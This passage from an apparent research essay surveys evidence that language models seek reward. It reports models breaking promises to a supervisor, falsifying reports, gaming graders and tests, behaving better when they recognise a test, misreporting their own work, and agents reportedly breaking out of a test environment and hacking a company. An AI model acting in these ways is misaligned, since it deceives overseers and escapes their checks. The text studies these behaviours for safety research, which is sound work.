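A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it and follow it for their sake. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

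The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed.

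The next experiment applied the method to honesty. Two copies of a model each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that they needed it to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

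| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version: promises broken | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version: promises broken | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it predicted that honesty would score well. The same was true in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

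The method also passed most checks on models whose loyalties the researchers had set. It did less well with a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training rather than their measure, and give some evidence, but it is a reason for caution about small gaps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports results for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and much less in the other, which fits Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

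In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the growth in reward-seeking with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The o3 study's strongest evidence about a change of criterion concerns whether the model's behaviour follows the task or the grader's verdict. A model that switches to single quotation marks to please its grader hasn't tampered with anything. We also can't infer that reward has become its final aim, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to serve another aim, such as avoiding modification. If o3 did come to care more about the grader,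 the change was caused by OpenAI's training run, not by the model considering two standards and choosing between them.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

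Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn it in all 10,000. If the run had only that one kind of task, the trick could also earn reward in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

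Doing what users want also works across many tasks, so variety alone needn't favour reward-seeking over serving users. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders reward something users don't want, or when it is a more reliable way to score well. Training on more varied tasks with careless graders might therefore make the problem worse.

### How often the newest models cheat

News outlets reported in December 2026 that the newest models cheat far less, based on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the tracker's reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives more of the cheating rates.

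| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's category covers agents that tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they shouldn't, so the figures can't be read as rates of tampering. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This was careless and perhaps dishonest, but the agent didn't tamper with how it was evaluated.

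Other tests are less reassuring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment that month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

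Some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%.

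The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the extra line. But if a model behaves better when it believes somebody is measuring it, a low cheating rate in a test may overstate its honesty elsewhere. An inspector also needs to know how the model understood the task, as with GPT-6 Astra's use of a chess engine.

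### A model that chose its own rewards

A toy project from October 2026 may be the closest thing to a language model setting its own criterion. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose the rewards for its own training. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, moral dilemmas and the risks of AI. The model gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, without any instructions about what to reward. In half of the 60 runs, the request for a reward included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, while in the rest it was just a question about what reward the answer deserved.

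The training program compared 16 answers to each prompt and reinforced those with the higher rewards. It didn't directly reinforce naming a high number, so the design was more careful than one in which the grade is the only target. But answers that tended to get high ratings still became more common.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some wrote that they had human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One described its own answer as complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong counts this last case as reward hacking. Such praise could plausibly lead the model to give its own answer a high mark.

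These models influenced their own training more than Llama did, and some had been told they could. But there is little sign of reasoned revision. Nobody asked them to state an earlier criterion or explain what was wrong with it, and they gave numbers rather than reasons. The spread of results also suggests that chance differences early in a run had a large effect. If the prompts had given the model a good reason to revise its values in a particular way, more of the runs would probably have produced similar results, although reasonable agents can choose different aims.

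The trained models' approval also does little to help distinguish tampering from legitimate revision. Many of the models answered "yes" to almost any question, so a "yes" when asked whether they had feelings or liked their new character would be weak evidence.

None of these experiments shows a model revising its own criterion in response to reasons. A model can change its mind when someone points out a flaw in its plan, but the change is normally lost after the conversation unless a memory file or further training preserves it. A convincing case would need a record of the model's earlier aim, the reasons it changed, and a lasting change in behavior without reminders of those reasons. Eko, the agent that played on a simulated island, kept notes of this sort, but they are better evidence of what it learned to do than of a change in what it valued.

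### Endorsing values that came from training

In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have and invites Claude to question those values. It hopes that Claude will endorse them on reflection and come to hold them as its own. The company says it wants to know if Claude disagrees, and that its decisions could change as a result.

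Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so Anthropic doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got the values right. The warehouse robot raised the same difficulty, because its edit made it approve of its new aim. Claude's case is less extreme, because Anthropic gives reasons that other people can assess and that Claude may be able to criticise. But training might produce Claude's approval directly, without the reasons having any influence on it.

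In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence its own training or values in ways that the people responsible for it wouldn't allow. Claude may argue that one of its values is mistaken, but it should leave the change to Anthropic. Claude can therefore review a motive, as Weimer's condition requires, but needs somebody else's help to drop it.

This is a sensible precaution while nobody can reliably tell a model's reasoned revision from tampering. It also means that a legitimate revision by Claude would normally start as a proposal, which people would examine and then carry out through training. Whether to call the result Claude's own revision would depend on how much Claude's argument contributed to their decision.

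### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Someone judging such a proposal would want to know whether the model's stated reasons were its actual ones. Models often say in conversation that they wouldn't cheat, and then cheat. METR found that models could recognise that their exploits went against users' intentions and, when asked, said they wouldn't use such strategies. Constantin reports that most of the models the UK institute tested wouldn't admit afterwards that they had cheated. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work were also unreliable. In some solutions that peralice examined, the numbers it claimed to have used differed from those in its code, and the differences affected what the code did.

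Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading this reasoning seems more promising than asking them about it afterwards. For example, Højmark and colleagues quote reasoning in which a version of o3 worked out that graders usually reward passing tests, planned to make a promise and break it, and described this as "explicit deception". A similar passage in a person's diary would be strong evidence that they intended to deceive.

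But models do not always write down their reasoning about graders. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without writing about the grader in their reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

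The written reasoning can also present an exploit as ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the functions that evaluate the result. As quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes and concluded that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The reasoning would read the same whether such a model sincerely misunderstood the task or had learned to describe shortcuts in acceptable terms.

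Training gives a model a further reason to produce acceptable explanations, since graders may score what it writes as well as what it does. One model that Højmark and colleagues tested decided that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The choice was right by the users' standard, and if the model had left out its reasoning about graders, it would have seemed to care about users.

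Interventions on the model are better evidence than its explanations. Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Researchers could test whether a supposed revision depended on the prospect of a better grade by using the o3 method to give copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders favour the new value.
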